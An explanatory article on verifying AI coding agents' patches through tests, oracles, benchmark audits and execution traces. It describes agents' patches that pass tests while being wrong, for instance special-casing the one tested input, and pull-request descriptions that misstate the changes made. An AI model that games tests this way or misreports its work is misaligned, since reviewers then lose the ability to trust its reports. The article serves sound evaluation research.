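# Runtime verification of AI-written code patches: what execution traces and spectrum-based fault localisation reveal about unintended behaviour, and what they miss

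## What it means to check a code change

An AI coding agent is a large language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. When asked to change an existing program, it returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the program's files. Whoever receives the patch has to decide whether it does what was asked. They can read the edits. They can also run the changed program, record what it does, and compare the record with what it should have done.

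Much of this work takes place on GitHub, a site where programmers keep repositories (a project's files together with their history). A user writes an issue, which is a short bug report or feature request, and assigns it to the agent. The agent works in its own temporary environment, where it can explore the code, make changes and run automated tests, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. GitHub says the agent first makes a plan and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a patch into the project, with a written description of the change. The agent then writes and tests the code, and finally requests a review from the person who assigned the issue.

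More than 40 per cent of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub put the September count at 110 million. At that volume, reviewers rely heavily on the agent's description of the change and its report that the tests pass.

### A small program and three patches

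The Python function below turns text into a port number. Port numbers range from 0 to 65535 and identify which program on a computer receives a network connection.

```
    def parse_port(s):
1       s = s.strip()
2       if s == "":
3           return 80
4       n = int(s)
5       if n > 65535:
6           raise ValueError(s)
7       return n
```

Line 1 removes surrounding spaces. An empty string gives the default port, 80. For anything else, line 4 converts the text to a whole number, and lines 5 and 6 reject numbers above 65535 by raising a ValueError, Python's standard error for an unusable value. The function has a bug. Given "-1", it returns −1, which is not a valid port. A user files the issue "negative ports should raise ValueError".

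Other parts of the program pass "0" to parse_port and rely on getting 0 back, because port 0 is the conventional way to ask the operating system to choose a free port. The issue doesn't mention this and no test covers it, but the user would certainly want it to keep working.

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a chosen input and checks the result. This function has four. The empty string must give 80, "8080" must give 8080, "70000" must raise a ValueError, and so must "-1". Here are three patches that pass all four:

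```
Patch A (too broad)       5       if n <= 0 or n > 65535:

Patch B (special-cased)   3a      if s == "-1":
                          3b          raise ValueError(s)

Patch C (correct)         5       if n < 0 or n > 65535:
```

Patches A and C replace line 5. Patch B leaves line 5 alone and inserts two lines after line 3. Two inputs outside the test suite are enough to tell the three apart:

| Input | Has a test? | Before the patch | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
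|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "" | yes | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| "8080" | yes | 8080 | 8080 | 8080 | 8080 |
| "70000" | yes | ValueError | ValueError | ValueError | ValueError |
| "-1" | yes | −1 | ValueError | ValueError | ValueError |
| "-2" | no | −2 | ValueError | −2 | ValueError |
| "0" | no | 0 | ValueError | 0 | 0 |

Patch B even lets minus one through if someone types it as "-01", since line 3a compares text and not numbers.

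### Tests and oracles

The "-1" test fails on the original program and passes on the patched one, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. The other three pass on both versions and are pass-to-pass tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents that later benchmarks have widely imitated, uses both terms. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept only merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. It then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of each change, and discarded every case without a fail-to-pass test. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and it succeeds if its patch applies and the tests pass. A median of 51 further tests per task check that older functionality still works.

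These two sorts of test support different claims, and Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that evaluators should report them separately. A fail-to-pass test shows that the patch changed the behaviour in the complaint, but perhaps only for one example of it. Here "-1" represents every negative number, which lets Patch B pass. Pass-to-pass tests show that certain old behaviours survived. None of them tests "0", so Patch A passes too. All the tests except the empty-string test execute the changed line, line 5, but knowing this helps little because a test can run a line without checking what matters about it.

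In everyday use, unlike in the benchmark, a new issue usually arrives without a fail-to-pass test, so the agent writes one itself. Wu and colleagues point out that this test can be based on the same misreading of the issue as the patch.

Checking a program's output requires a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether the output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. It defines an oracle D as a partial function from test activity (what the tester does to the program and then observes) to true or false. "Partial" means that D may have no value for some activity. The paper also defines an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts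 everything that is right (G(a) implies D(a)).

The four tests for parse_port define a D on four inputs. "0" is not one of them, so this D cannot distinguish Patch A from Patch C.

Real oracles sometimes accept wrong patches and sometimes reject correct ones. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches of three early repair tools and found acceptance tests that checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, which usually signals a normal end. Such a test is unsound because it accepts wrong output. A test that requires the exact wording of one developer's error message rejects patches that solve the problem but phrase the message differently.

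It also matters where an oracle gets its authority. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them, and asked what one would point to in defending a verdict. They distinguish seven sources:

- a description of the intended behaviour
- the current code and its existing tests
- an earlier version of the program
- a separate implementation
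- criteria that a person supplies
- plain signs of trouble such as a crash
- the model's own knowledge

Just over half of the studies reach their verdicts without a specification. Two of the sources they use instead are poorly suited to checking a patch. An earlier version of the code is an unreliable guide to the behaviour the patch is meant to change, and a model's own knowledge is weak evidence when the same model wrote the patch.

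### Four meanings of "the patch works"

When people say a patch works, they may mean that it passes its tests, does what its description says, does what the requester wanted, or has no other effects. Suppose all three patches to parse_port arrive with the same description, "Negative ports now raise ValueError."

All three pass their tests. That is the easiest of the four claims to check, and it concerns four inputs.

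The description is true of Patches A and C, though it omits Patch A's change to "0". It is false of Patch B, which still returns −2 for "-2". Outright mismatches between description and code appear to be uncommon in practice. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flagged 406 (1.7 per cent) as badly mismatched. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched cases by hand. In 45.4 per cent of these, the description listed changes that the patch did not contain, and in 22.0 per cent it omitted significant changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits.

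This is mildly reassuring, but the 1.7 per cent is a rough figure because the score caught only 55 per cent of the mismatches that human annotators had marked in a sample of 600. More importantly, both studies compared words with edits without running the code. Gong and colleagues' score combines whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the patch touches the kinds of file that the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. Patch B would probably do well on all three despite its false description, because it is a small change to the right file and the description is a short one about negative ports.

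The requester's intent is harder to establish. The average SWE-bench issue is 195 words long and the average codebase 438,000 lines, so the issue leaves out most of what the requester takes for granted. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) notes that an issue may also underspecify the root cause. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that each system has a single true oracle, since engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct, and suggests that for practical purposes the author of the pull request could decide. That convention can work among colleagues, but if the author is an agent, it lets the agent decide what the requester wanted, which is what is in doubt.

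Patches A and B both fail on intent, for opposite reasons. Patch A breaks "0", while Patch B changes the result only for "-1" and leaves every other negative number as it was. A check that looked only for unwanted extras would therefore clear Patch B. Extras also don't always show up in the return value. If Patch C had an added line that wrote every port to a file, the function would still return the right answers while doing something nobody requested. Some extras are harmless or even welcome, so finding one is a reason to look closer before judging the patch.

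Research on automated program repair also distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones. A patch is plausible if it passes the tests used to validate it. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines a correct patch as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". All three patches to parse_port are plausible, but only Patch C is correct. A correct patch does not have to match the developer's own fix. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed textually from the developers' fixes.

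*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a plausible but incorrect patch to the algebra library SymPy. A user had found that creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 raised an error about imaginary coordinates whenever a setting named "evaluate" was off. The developers repaired the faulty check. An agent's patch instead skipped the check when the setting was off. It passed the benchmark's tests, but it also lets through points with truly imaginary coordinates. Incorrect patches that pass the tests are common enough to distort benchmark scores.

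One can write down exactly what a correct patch to parse_port has to do. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of a patch specification, which describes how the patched program should differ from the original. Here it needs two clauses. For every string that line 4 converts to a negative number, the old version returns that number and the new version raises a ValueError. For every other string, the new version does what the old one did. Patch A violates the second clause and Patch B the first. Few projects have such specifications, because writing them by hand takes a lot of work, and even this one has to decide whether "-0" is a negative port, which the issue does not settle. Line 4 turns "-0" into 0, so Patch C accepts it, and only the requester could say whether that is fine.

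### Why no number of passing runs is a proof

A function like parse_port accepts infinitely many strings, but any set of tests tries only finitely many. However long the list of tested strings, someone could write a patch like Patch B that handles every string on the list properly but fails on one outside it. Its test results would be identical to those of a correct patch. Where the possible inputs are finite, a tester could in principle try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes. But Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, calculated that testing all 2^54 multiplications of two 27-bit integers on one circuit would take more than 10,000 years with the hardware of his day. By contrast, a single run of Patch A on "0" is enough to show that the patch is wrong.

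Dijkstra concluded that one has to take a mechanism's inner structure into account instead of treating it as a black box. Runtime evidence partly does this, since it can show what happened inside a run or how several runs compare, but it covers only the runs that someone made. It comes in four kinds. An execution trace records the events of one run, such as the lines it reached and the values it computed. For example, a trace of Patch B on "-1" ends at line 3b, before line 4 has converted anything. A runtime monitor checks such events against a written rule, for instance that parse_port never returns a negative number. Before-and-after comparison runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and reports where they differ, which exposes Patch A as soon as someone tries "0". Spectrum-based fault localisation compares the lines that ran in failing tests with those that ran in passing ones,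 and gives each line a suspiciousness score that suggests where to look first.

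## How often tests accept a wrong patch

A false acceptance is a wrong patch that passes its tests, like Patches A and B, and a false rejection is a correct patch that fails them. Most measurements of both come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after developers screened out tasks with unclear issues or unfair tests. Each task includes the patch that the project's developers merged, so researchers have a reference to compare an agent's patch with, which they would not have for an everyday issue.

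### Running the whole test suite

Wang and colleagues, who reported the SymPy patch described earlier, examined 877 plausible patches for these tasks: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands. These agents are now old and passed only 53 to 62 per cent of the tasks.

SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the developers edited in the pull request that fixed the issue, so a patch can break something tested in another file and still count as a success. Wang and colleagues ran all of a project's test files, once with the agent's patch and once with the developers', and looked for tests that only the agent's patch failed. They reran those tests 20 times with the developers' patch to discard flaky ones, which pass or fail at random, and they ignored tests of coding style.

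Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8 per cent) failed. One of them changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an old format, and the result apparently no longer worked with Django's own decoder. Django already had a test for the decoder, but the benchmark skipped the file containing it. Counting such patches as failures lowers the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. This is the most reliable figure in the study because it rests on the projects' own tests and doesn't require anyone to interpret an issue.

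### Writing a test that separates two patches

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look beyond the existing tests. It compares the program with the agent's patch to the program with the developers' patch and searches for a divergence, meaning a difference in behaviour on the same input. An input that reveals a divergence is called a witness input.

Patches often change internal functions, and calling these directly with odd values can reveal differences that no user would ever encounter. PatchDiff therefore uses call traces, which record which function called which during a run, to choose the functions it tests. It adds instrumentation (code that reports events as the program runs) to the functions that either patch modifies, then runs the project's tests on both versions. Each trace leads from a test to a modified function, and PatchDiff targets the first function on that path outside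 the test files. For example, if a test calls load_config, which calls read_server, which calls parse_port, then a patch to parse_port makes load_config a target. Developers already test such a function directly, so they probably have definite expectations of it.

PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets per patch, preferring those with the shortest path to the changed code. For each target, it prompts the language model GPT-4o mini with both patches, the relevant code and example traces. The model has to reason about how the patches differ and then write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It produces ten answers per target and gets up to two rounds to repair tests that fail with both patches. PatchDiff then runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps only those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

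This procedure found a divergence in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 per cent), and 215 of those had passed the full developer suite. The true number is probably higher, because GPT-4o mini was a small model even then and failing to find a divergence doesn't prove that two patches behave alike.

### The Point2D patch

SymPy's Point2D class represents points in the plane, and their coordinates must be real numbers. Before creating a point, the program looks at im(a), the imaginary part of each coordinate a. Slightly simplified, the three versions of the check are:

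```
Before the patch     if im(a): raise ValueError
Agent's patch        if evaluate and im(a): raise ValueError
Developers' patch    if im(a).is_zero is False: raise ValueError
```

Python treats the number 0 as false and other numbers as true, so the original check normally works. But when SymPy's "evaluate" setting is off, im returns something that counts as true for any coordinate, which causes the false alarm about (1, 2). The developers' version explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is zero.

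| Point | Evaluation | Before the patch | Agent's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| (1, 2) | off | error | accepted | accepted |
| (i, 1) | on | error | error | error |
| (i, 1) | off | error | accepted | error |

Both patches fix the reported case, shown in the second row. PatchDiff's test tries to create the point (i, 1) with evaluation off and checks for an error, which only the developers' patch raises. A reviewer reading the two edits would first have to find out how `im` and `is_zero` behave, but running the test once reveals the fault. The program also rejected this point before it was patched, so comparing the agent's patch with the old version would have exposed the change too.

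### Why a divergence is not yet an error

The divergence in the Point2D case clearly reveals a mistake, but divergences often don't. If another agent fixed parse_port by rejecting every string that begins with a minus sign, its patch would differ from Patch C only on "-0" and other spellings of minus zero. The issue doesn't specify how to handle those inputs, so the divergence would show only that the two agents made different choices.

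Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 divergent patches by hand, using the issue, the project's code and all the test results. They judged 22 (28.6 per cent) certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In two of the correct cases, the divergence came from a change in the developers' patch that was unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the generated test used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour.

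One undecided patch concerns the plotting library Matplotlib. A user could not save a figure to a file because its canvas cannot be saved. The agent's patch drops the canvas on saving and leaves it empty after loading, while the developers' patch makes it available again. Dropping a part that can't be saved is common practice, and the issue doesn't mention what a reloaded figure should contain.

Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, six fixed it only for some inputs, three contained unnecessary changes that altered behaviour, and two had plain coding errors. Of all 22, eleven had passed the full developer suite. Among all 77 patches, 21 diverged because the agent changed something that the developers left alone, and only 4 because the agent left out a change. This suggests that unrequested behaviour deserves at least as much attention as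 missing behaviour, although PatchDiff may be better at finding additions.

The study extrapolates from this sample to all 877 plausible patches. If 22 in 77 divergent patches are wrong, about 74 of the 260 divergent patches would be wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developer suite without PatchDiff finding a divergence. Together these make up about 11 per cent of the plausible patches. The three tools had passed 58.5 per cent of the tasks on average, so their scores were about 6.4 points too high. The abstract gives 6.2 points, but the numbers in the results section support the 6.4 reported there. Wu and colleagues stress that the extrapolation holds only if the sample is representative. It also counts the 51 undecided patches as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the estimate would rise from 11 to about 31 per cent.

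### Strengthening the tests

Researchers can also write better tests and count how many accepted patches then fail. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests, then reviewed by hand the cases where an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. Across Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite, they found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as successes. The program that reads the test logs had also misread some of them, and fixing it exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

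*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method and rejected far more patches. It took 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the end-of-2025 Verified leaderboard and strengthened the tests in two stages.

The first stage aims to increase coverage, the set of program elements that the tests execute. GPT-5 writes an initial set of tests and loosens any that seem tied to the details of the developers' patch. A program-slicing tool then finds lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes more tests for any of those lines that no test has reached.

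In the second stage, the model acts as a careless programmer and writes mutants, which are variants of the developers' patch meant to contain subtle faults that the original tests miss. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the developers' patch. If a faulty mutant passes the strengthened tests, the model writes a test to catch it. If a mutant that is just as good as the developers' patch fails them, the model relaxes the test responsible.

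The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78 per cent). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it from first place to fifth. Covering more code contributed little by itself. The initial generated tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points, adding the coverage tests increased the drop to 11.3, and adding the mutants increased it to 14.6. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, so a low count of wrong patches may only reflect weak tests.

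Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may have been correct. Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where a test still required something specific to the developers' patch. They revised or removed those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejections, or 15 per cent. Wu and colleagues point out that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many correct patches the final tests reject.

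Even in the paper's main example, the rejected patches may not be wrong. A Django issue asked for database passwords to be passed through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The developers' patch converts the password to a string first. Twenty-five agents' patches don't, so they fail a new test that uses a numeric password. Converting the password is a sensible precaution, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35), but had no category for patches whose correctness is unclear. Wang and colleagues put two thirds of their sample in such a category. The one-in-five figure is therefore based on a less cautious standard than the 11 per cent from PatchDiff.

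### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct patches by checking for things that the task description does not specify. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of these tasks. One test imports a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three. Since OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark.

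OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing the new benchmark too, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated these by running code and tests, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the public tasks) to be broken. In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30 per cent.

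That figure covers more than false rejections. It also counts tasks with misleading instructions and tasks whose tests cover too little of the requested feature, which leads to false acceptances. The engineers named poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-led review. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

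Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, studied only false rejection. They used two language models to check whether each issue's fail-to-pass tests would reject some reasonable correct patch. The models flagged 23 per cent of Verified tasks and 35 per cent of public Pro tasks. On tasks whose quality was known from earlier reviews, they caught 89 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the good ones. In one flagged task, a Django date field crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue requires only that the field stop crashing, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0", so it rejects a patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates.

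Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 Verified submissions, of which 61 per cent passed. Because loosening any test lets more patches through, they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 per cent of patches passed those tests. Many of these patches missed a case closely related to the one in the issue. The 61 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how many of the failed patches were correct. At that limit, the agents' scores would rise by up to 12 points.

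So the leading scores on Verified may be up to 12 points too low for one reason and about 15 points too high for another. These errors affect different patches, so they don't cancel out for someone deciding whether to merge a particular one.

### Newer agents and repaired benchmarks

The figures from PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS concern agents from 2025 or earlier. In May 2026 the company Datacurve tested ten configurations of leading models on 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5 per cent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 per cent of the time. These numbers are weak evidence because a language model decided which patches were correct and Datacurve has a rival benchmark to promote.

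Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a stricter standard in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026). They studied SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents, and counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed the fault by running it. The script had to give the same output on the original program and the developers' version, but a different output on the patched one. Of 1,854 passing patches, 26.1 per cent were wrong and another 37.3 per cent remained undecided. The rule cannot detect incomplete fixes, because the original program and the developers' version give different outputs in those cases. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without knowing the verdicts, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12, so the rule may also count some correct patches as wrong. The patches came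 from a small model with 9 billion parameters, so the rate may not apply to leading agents.

The same audit found tests that rejected valid patches in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks. The models showed this by writing an alternative patch that followed the issue and running the tests to see it fail. In one training set, 74 per cent of the tasks that the small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved, so much of the apparent difficulty came from bad grading.

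Leading models of late 2026 pass almost every SWE-Bench Pro task once the faulty tasks are repaired or removed. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. In 141 of those 480, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. To check a rewritten instruction, they had an engineer who had not seen the original task write a patch from it alone, and kept the rewrite only if the patch passed. On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 96.9 per cent.

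These scores don't measure how many of the passing patches are wrong. Blind rewriting is a good check against false rejection, but it does little to detect false acceptance. Dan and colleagues dealt with weak tests mainly by discarding 33 tasks where they had noticed them. In one, the tests exercised only the error handling of a new cache (a store for quick reuse of data), so a cache that never stored or returned anything passed. Unlike SWE-ABS, they did not write new tests to find more such cases.

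### Tests that agents write for themselves

All these benchmarks grade with tests that human developers wrote, but the tests that agents write for new issues also accept many wrong patches. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks that used generated tests to judge patches. Of the patches that passed, 21.8 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0 per cent of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's held-out tests, which the models could not see while writing the patches. When the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed, but the shares of passing patches that failed the held-out tests rose to 25.5 and 35.9 per cent. Both models are old, and a few of these failures may be false rejections by the held-out tests.

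*SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests on 619 tasks, using a large pool of agents' patches for comparison. A good set of tests should fail on the buggy program, pass on the developers' version, accept every correct patch in a sample and reject every incorrect one. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration distinguished the buggy program from the developers' version on 59 per cent of the tasks, but met all the conditions on only 9 per cent. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, which may themselves accept wrong patches or reject correct ones.

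## What an execution trace records

An execution trace is the sequence of events that a tool records during one run of a program, in the order they happened. Each event has a type (such as a function call or the execution of a line), a location in the code and sometimes a value. A trace keeps more of the run than a test result, which is only a pass or a fail. For example, a test that expects parse_port("-1") to raise a ValueError passes no matter which line raises it or why.

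In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) define a full trace as a sequence of states s0, s1, …, sT, each holding the values of all the variables in use at that step. Real tools record only part of the full trace. Two runs with the same full trace match at every level of detail, but runs that match at one level may differ at another.

A tool that records lines and values would give this for parse_port("-1") under the three patches:

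```
Patch A                 Patch B                 Patch C
1   s = "-1"            1   s = "-1"            1   s = "-1"
2   condition false     2   condition false     2   condition false
4   n = -1              3a  condition true      4   n = -1
5   condition true      3b  raises ValueError   5   condition true
6   raises ValueError                           6   raises ValueError
```

Patch B never reaches line 4, which is suspicious in a fix for negative numbers. Patches A and C have identical traces on this run because they differ only in how they treat zero, so recording more values from it would not separate them. Telling them apart requires a run on "0", where Patch A goes from line 5 to line 6 and Patch C to line 7.

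### Levels of detail

| What the tool records on "-1" | Patches A and C | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | lines 1, 2, 3a, 3b |
| Calls to Python functions | parse_port raises ValueError | the same |
| Branch sequence | 2 false, 5 true | 2 false, 3a true |
| Variable writes | s = "-1", n = −1 | s = "-1" |
| System calls | none | none |

Coverage is the level of recording that adds the least overhead. For nearly two decades, the popular Python tool coverage.py relied on sys.settrace, a hook that makes the interpreter call the tool's own function each time it executes a line. Coverage needs only one report per line, but the calls continue every time the line runs (Batchelder, 2025, *Faster branch coverage measurement*). In *SlipCover*, Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2023) measured a median overhead of 180 per cent for coverage.py, which turns a ten-second run into one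 of 28 seconds. Their tool, also called SlipCover, reduced this to 5 per cent. It inserts a small probe before each line and branch in the program's bytecode, the low-level instructions that the interpreter executes. After a probe has reported, SlipCover eventually overwrites its start with a jump past it.

Python 3.12 added the sys.monitoring interface, which Shannon (2021) proposed in *PEP 669*. It lets a tool turn off an event at one place in the code after receiving it once. Batchelder (2023), in *Coverage.py with sys.monitoring*, reported that the remaining overhead was often below 5 per cent.

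These savings are possible because coverage doesn't record the order in which lines ran or how many times each one ran. If a program using Patch C parses "8080" and then "-1", its coverage lists lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 but doesn't show which string reached line 6. Coverage is also a poor guide to correctness. The four tests reach every line and both outcomes of every condition in all three patches, so even the two wrong patches have full line and branch coverage.

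A call trace records when each function starts and how it ends, usually with its arguments and its return value or exception. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *DAIRA*, built a repair agent whose tracer captures only calls, returns and exceptions in chosen modules. They consider the overhead marginal next to the time the language model takes to respond. A call trace omits everything that happens inside a function between calls. On the input "-1", the trace is the same for all three patches unless the tool also records calls to built-in functions, because Patch B skips the call to int.

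A branch sequence records which way each condition went. Together with the code, it is normally enough to reconstruct the path through the program, but it contains no values, so "-1" and "-2" produce the same sequence under Patch C. Recording the whole sequence also adds more overhead than branch coverage, because the tool can't switch an event off after the first report and has to record every pass through a loop.

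Variable writes are harder to record in Python because Shannon's list of events doesn't include assignments. One solution is to inspect a function's variables as it runs and log the changes, as Haque, Babkin and colleagues did with the PySnooper library in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025). Another is to rewrite the source code so that it logs each operation, as the analysis framework DynaPyt does. *Anota* (2025), a paper on a tool for finding security flaws, cites slowdowns of 1.2 to 16 times for DynaPyt. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) warns that rewriting Python's own libraries this way is irreversible and often leads to unexpected errors.

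Even a list of writes is incomplete. Tools usually shorten long values, and the list can miss differences that the branch sequence shows. On the input "0", Patches A and C write the same values (s = "0", n = 0), but one then raises an error and the other returns.

System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or send data over a network. On Linux, the tool strace records them from outside the program, without changing its code. The slowdown from monitoring depends on what the program does. *Anota*'s monitor, which sits inside the Python interpreter, slowed a benchmark with silent logging by 1 per cent and one that writes formatted log messages by 118 per cent, because it inspects every byte written. A system-call trace does not record anything that stays in memory, so it cannot distinguish the three patches. It would, however, reveal the variant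 of Patch C that also writes every port to a file.

For compiled programs, a tool can instead insert probes into the machine code while the program runs. This slows the program even before the tool records anything. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of programs under DynamoRIO, a fast tool of this type, with no probes inserted. The runs took between 1.2 and 14 times as long as normal, and one program crashed DynamoRIO.

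### From a faulty line to a failed test

A fault can go unnoticed in a program for years because several conditions must be met before it shows. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) distinguished three of them: the program executes the faulty code, the faulty code corrupts the program's state, and the corruption spreads to the output. Later work added that an oracle must check the part of the result that is wrong, a condition that *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes explicitly.

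When Patch B runs on "-2", it reaches line 3a, whose condition is too narrow. The condition is false where a correct check for negative numbers would be true, so the run continues as if the port were valid and returns −2 to the caller. A test that calls parse_port("-2") and ignores the result still passes.

Coverage shows only that the program reached the code. The "8080" test executes Patch A's faulty condition on line 5, but the condition is correctly false for 8080, so no error occurs. The "-1" test also executes the condition and produces the right result.

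A program can also compute a wrong intermediate value and still return the right output. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a function that should add 2 to its input but multiplies it by 3. If the result is positive, the function then returns the remainder after division by 4. For the input 4, the faulty version computes 12 and returns 0, while the correct version computes 6 and returns 2. For the input 5, the faulty version computes 15 and the correct version computes 7, but both return 3. A test on 5 therefore passes, although a trace of the variable writes would contain the wrong value, 15.

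Jahangirova and colleagues measured how often corrupted program state vanishes before it affects a visible result. They studied 386 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects. For each bug, they aimed to generate 1,000 runs through the faulty method, and they compared its state with that of the fixed version at matching points. When they tested methods individually, the rate was negligible (0 per cent in their summary). When they ran a whole program, a JavaScript compiler with 132 of the bugs, it was 11.4 per cent. They conclude that unit tests need only check a method's visible results, but that tests of a whole system should also check intermediate steps.

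The unit-level result is less reassuring than it seems because Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method, whereas a typical test checks one or two things. They also had the fixed version, so they knew that 15 should have been 7. A trace of an agent's patch records the intermediate values but doesn't show whether any of them is wrong.

### Why traces of the same code differ

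One of Haque and colleagues' traces includes the entry "helper = <function search.<locals>.helper at 0x7fd455b89040>". The hexadecimal number is the function's memory address, which can change from run to run. A tool that compares traces as plain text has to replace addresses with stable labels and remove timestamps, or it could report differences even when the program behaved identically.

Traces can also differ because the program actually ran differently. It may read the clock, receive network data in a different order, or run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns or run at the same time. If two threads call parse_port at once, their events may interleave differently on each run. Someone comparing one run from before a patch with one from after it can't tell whether the patch caused a change in the order.

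O'Callahan and colleagues' tool, rr, records every outside influence on a run, including the results of system calls, the arrival of signals and the switches between threads, so that a developer can replay the run exactly, as often as they like. Recording took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as a normal run on four of their workloads, but 7.9 times as long on a parallel software build, because rr runs only one thread at a time. rr also can't reproduce bugs that depend on how processors reorder memory accesses. Since a replay has to follow the recorded run exactly, a recording of the old version can't show what the patched version would have done in the same circumstances.

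Recording a program can also change its behaviour. Gregg (2014), in *strace Wow Much Syscall*, explains that strace pauses the program at the start and end of every system call. These pauses can hide a bug that appears only when one thread gets ahead of another, or expose one that users never see. Shannon warns that profilers (tools that measure where a program spends its time) distort their own measurements when they instrument the code.

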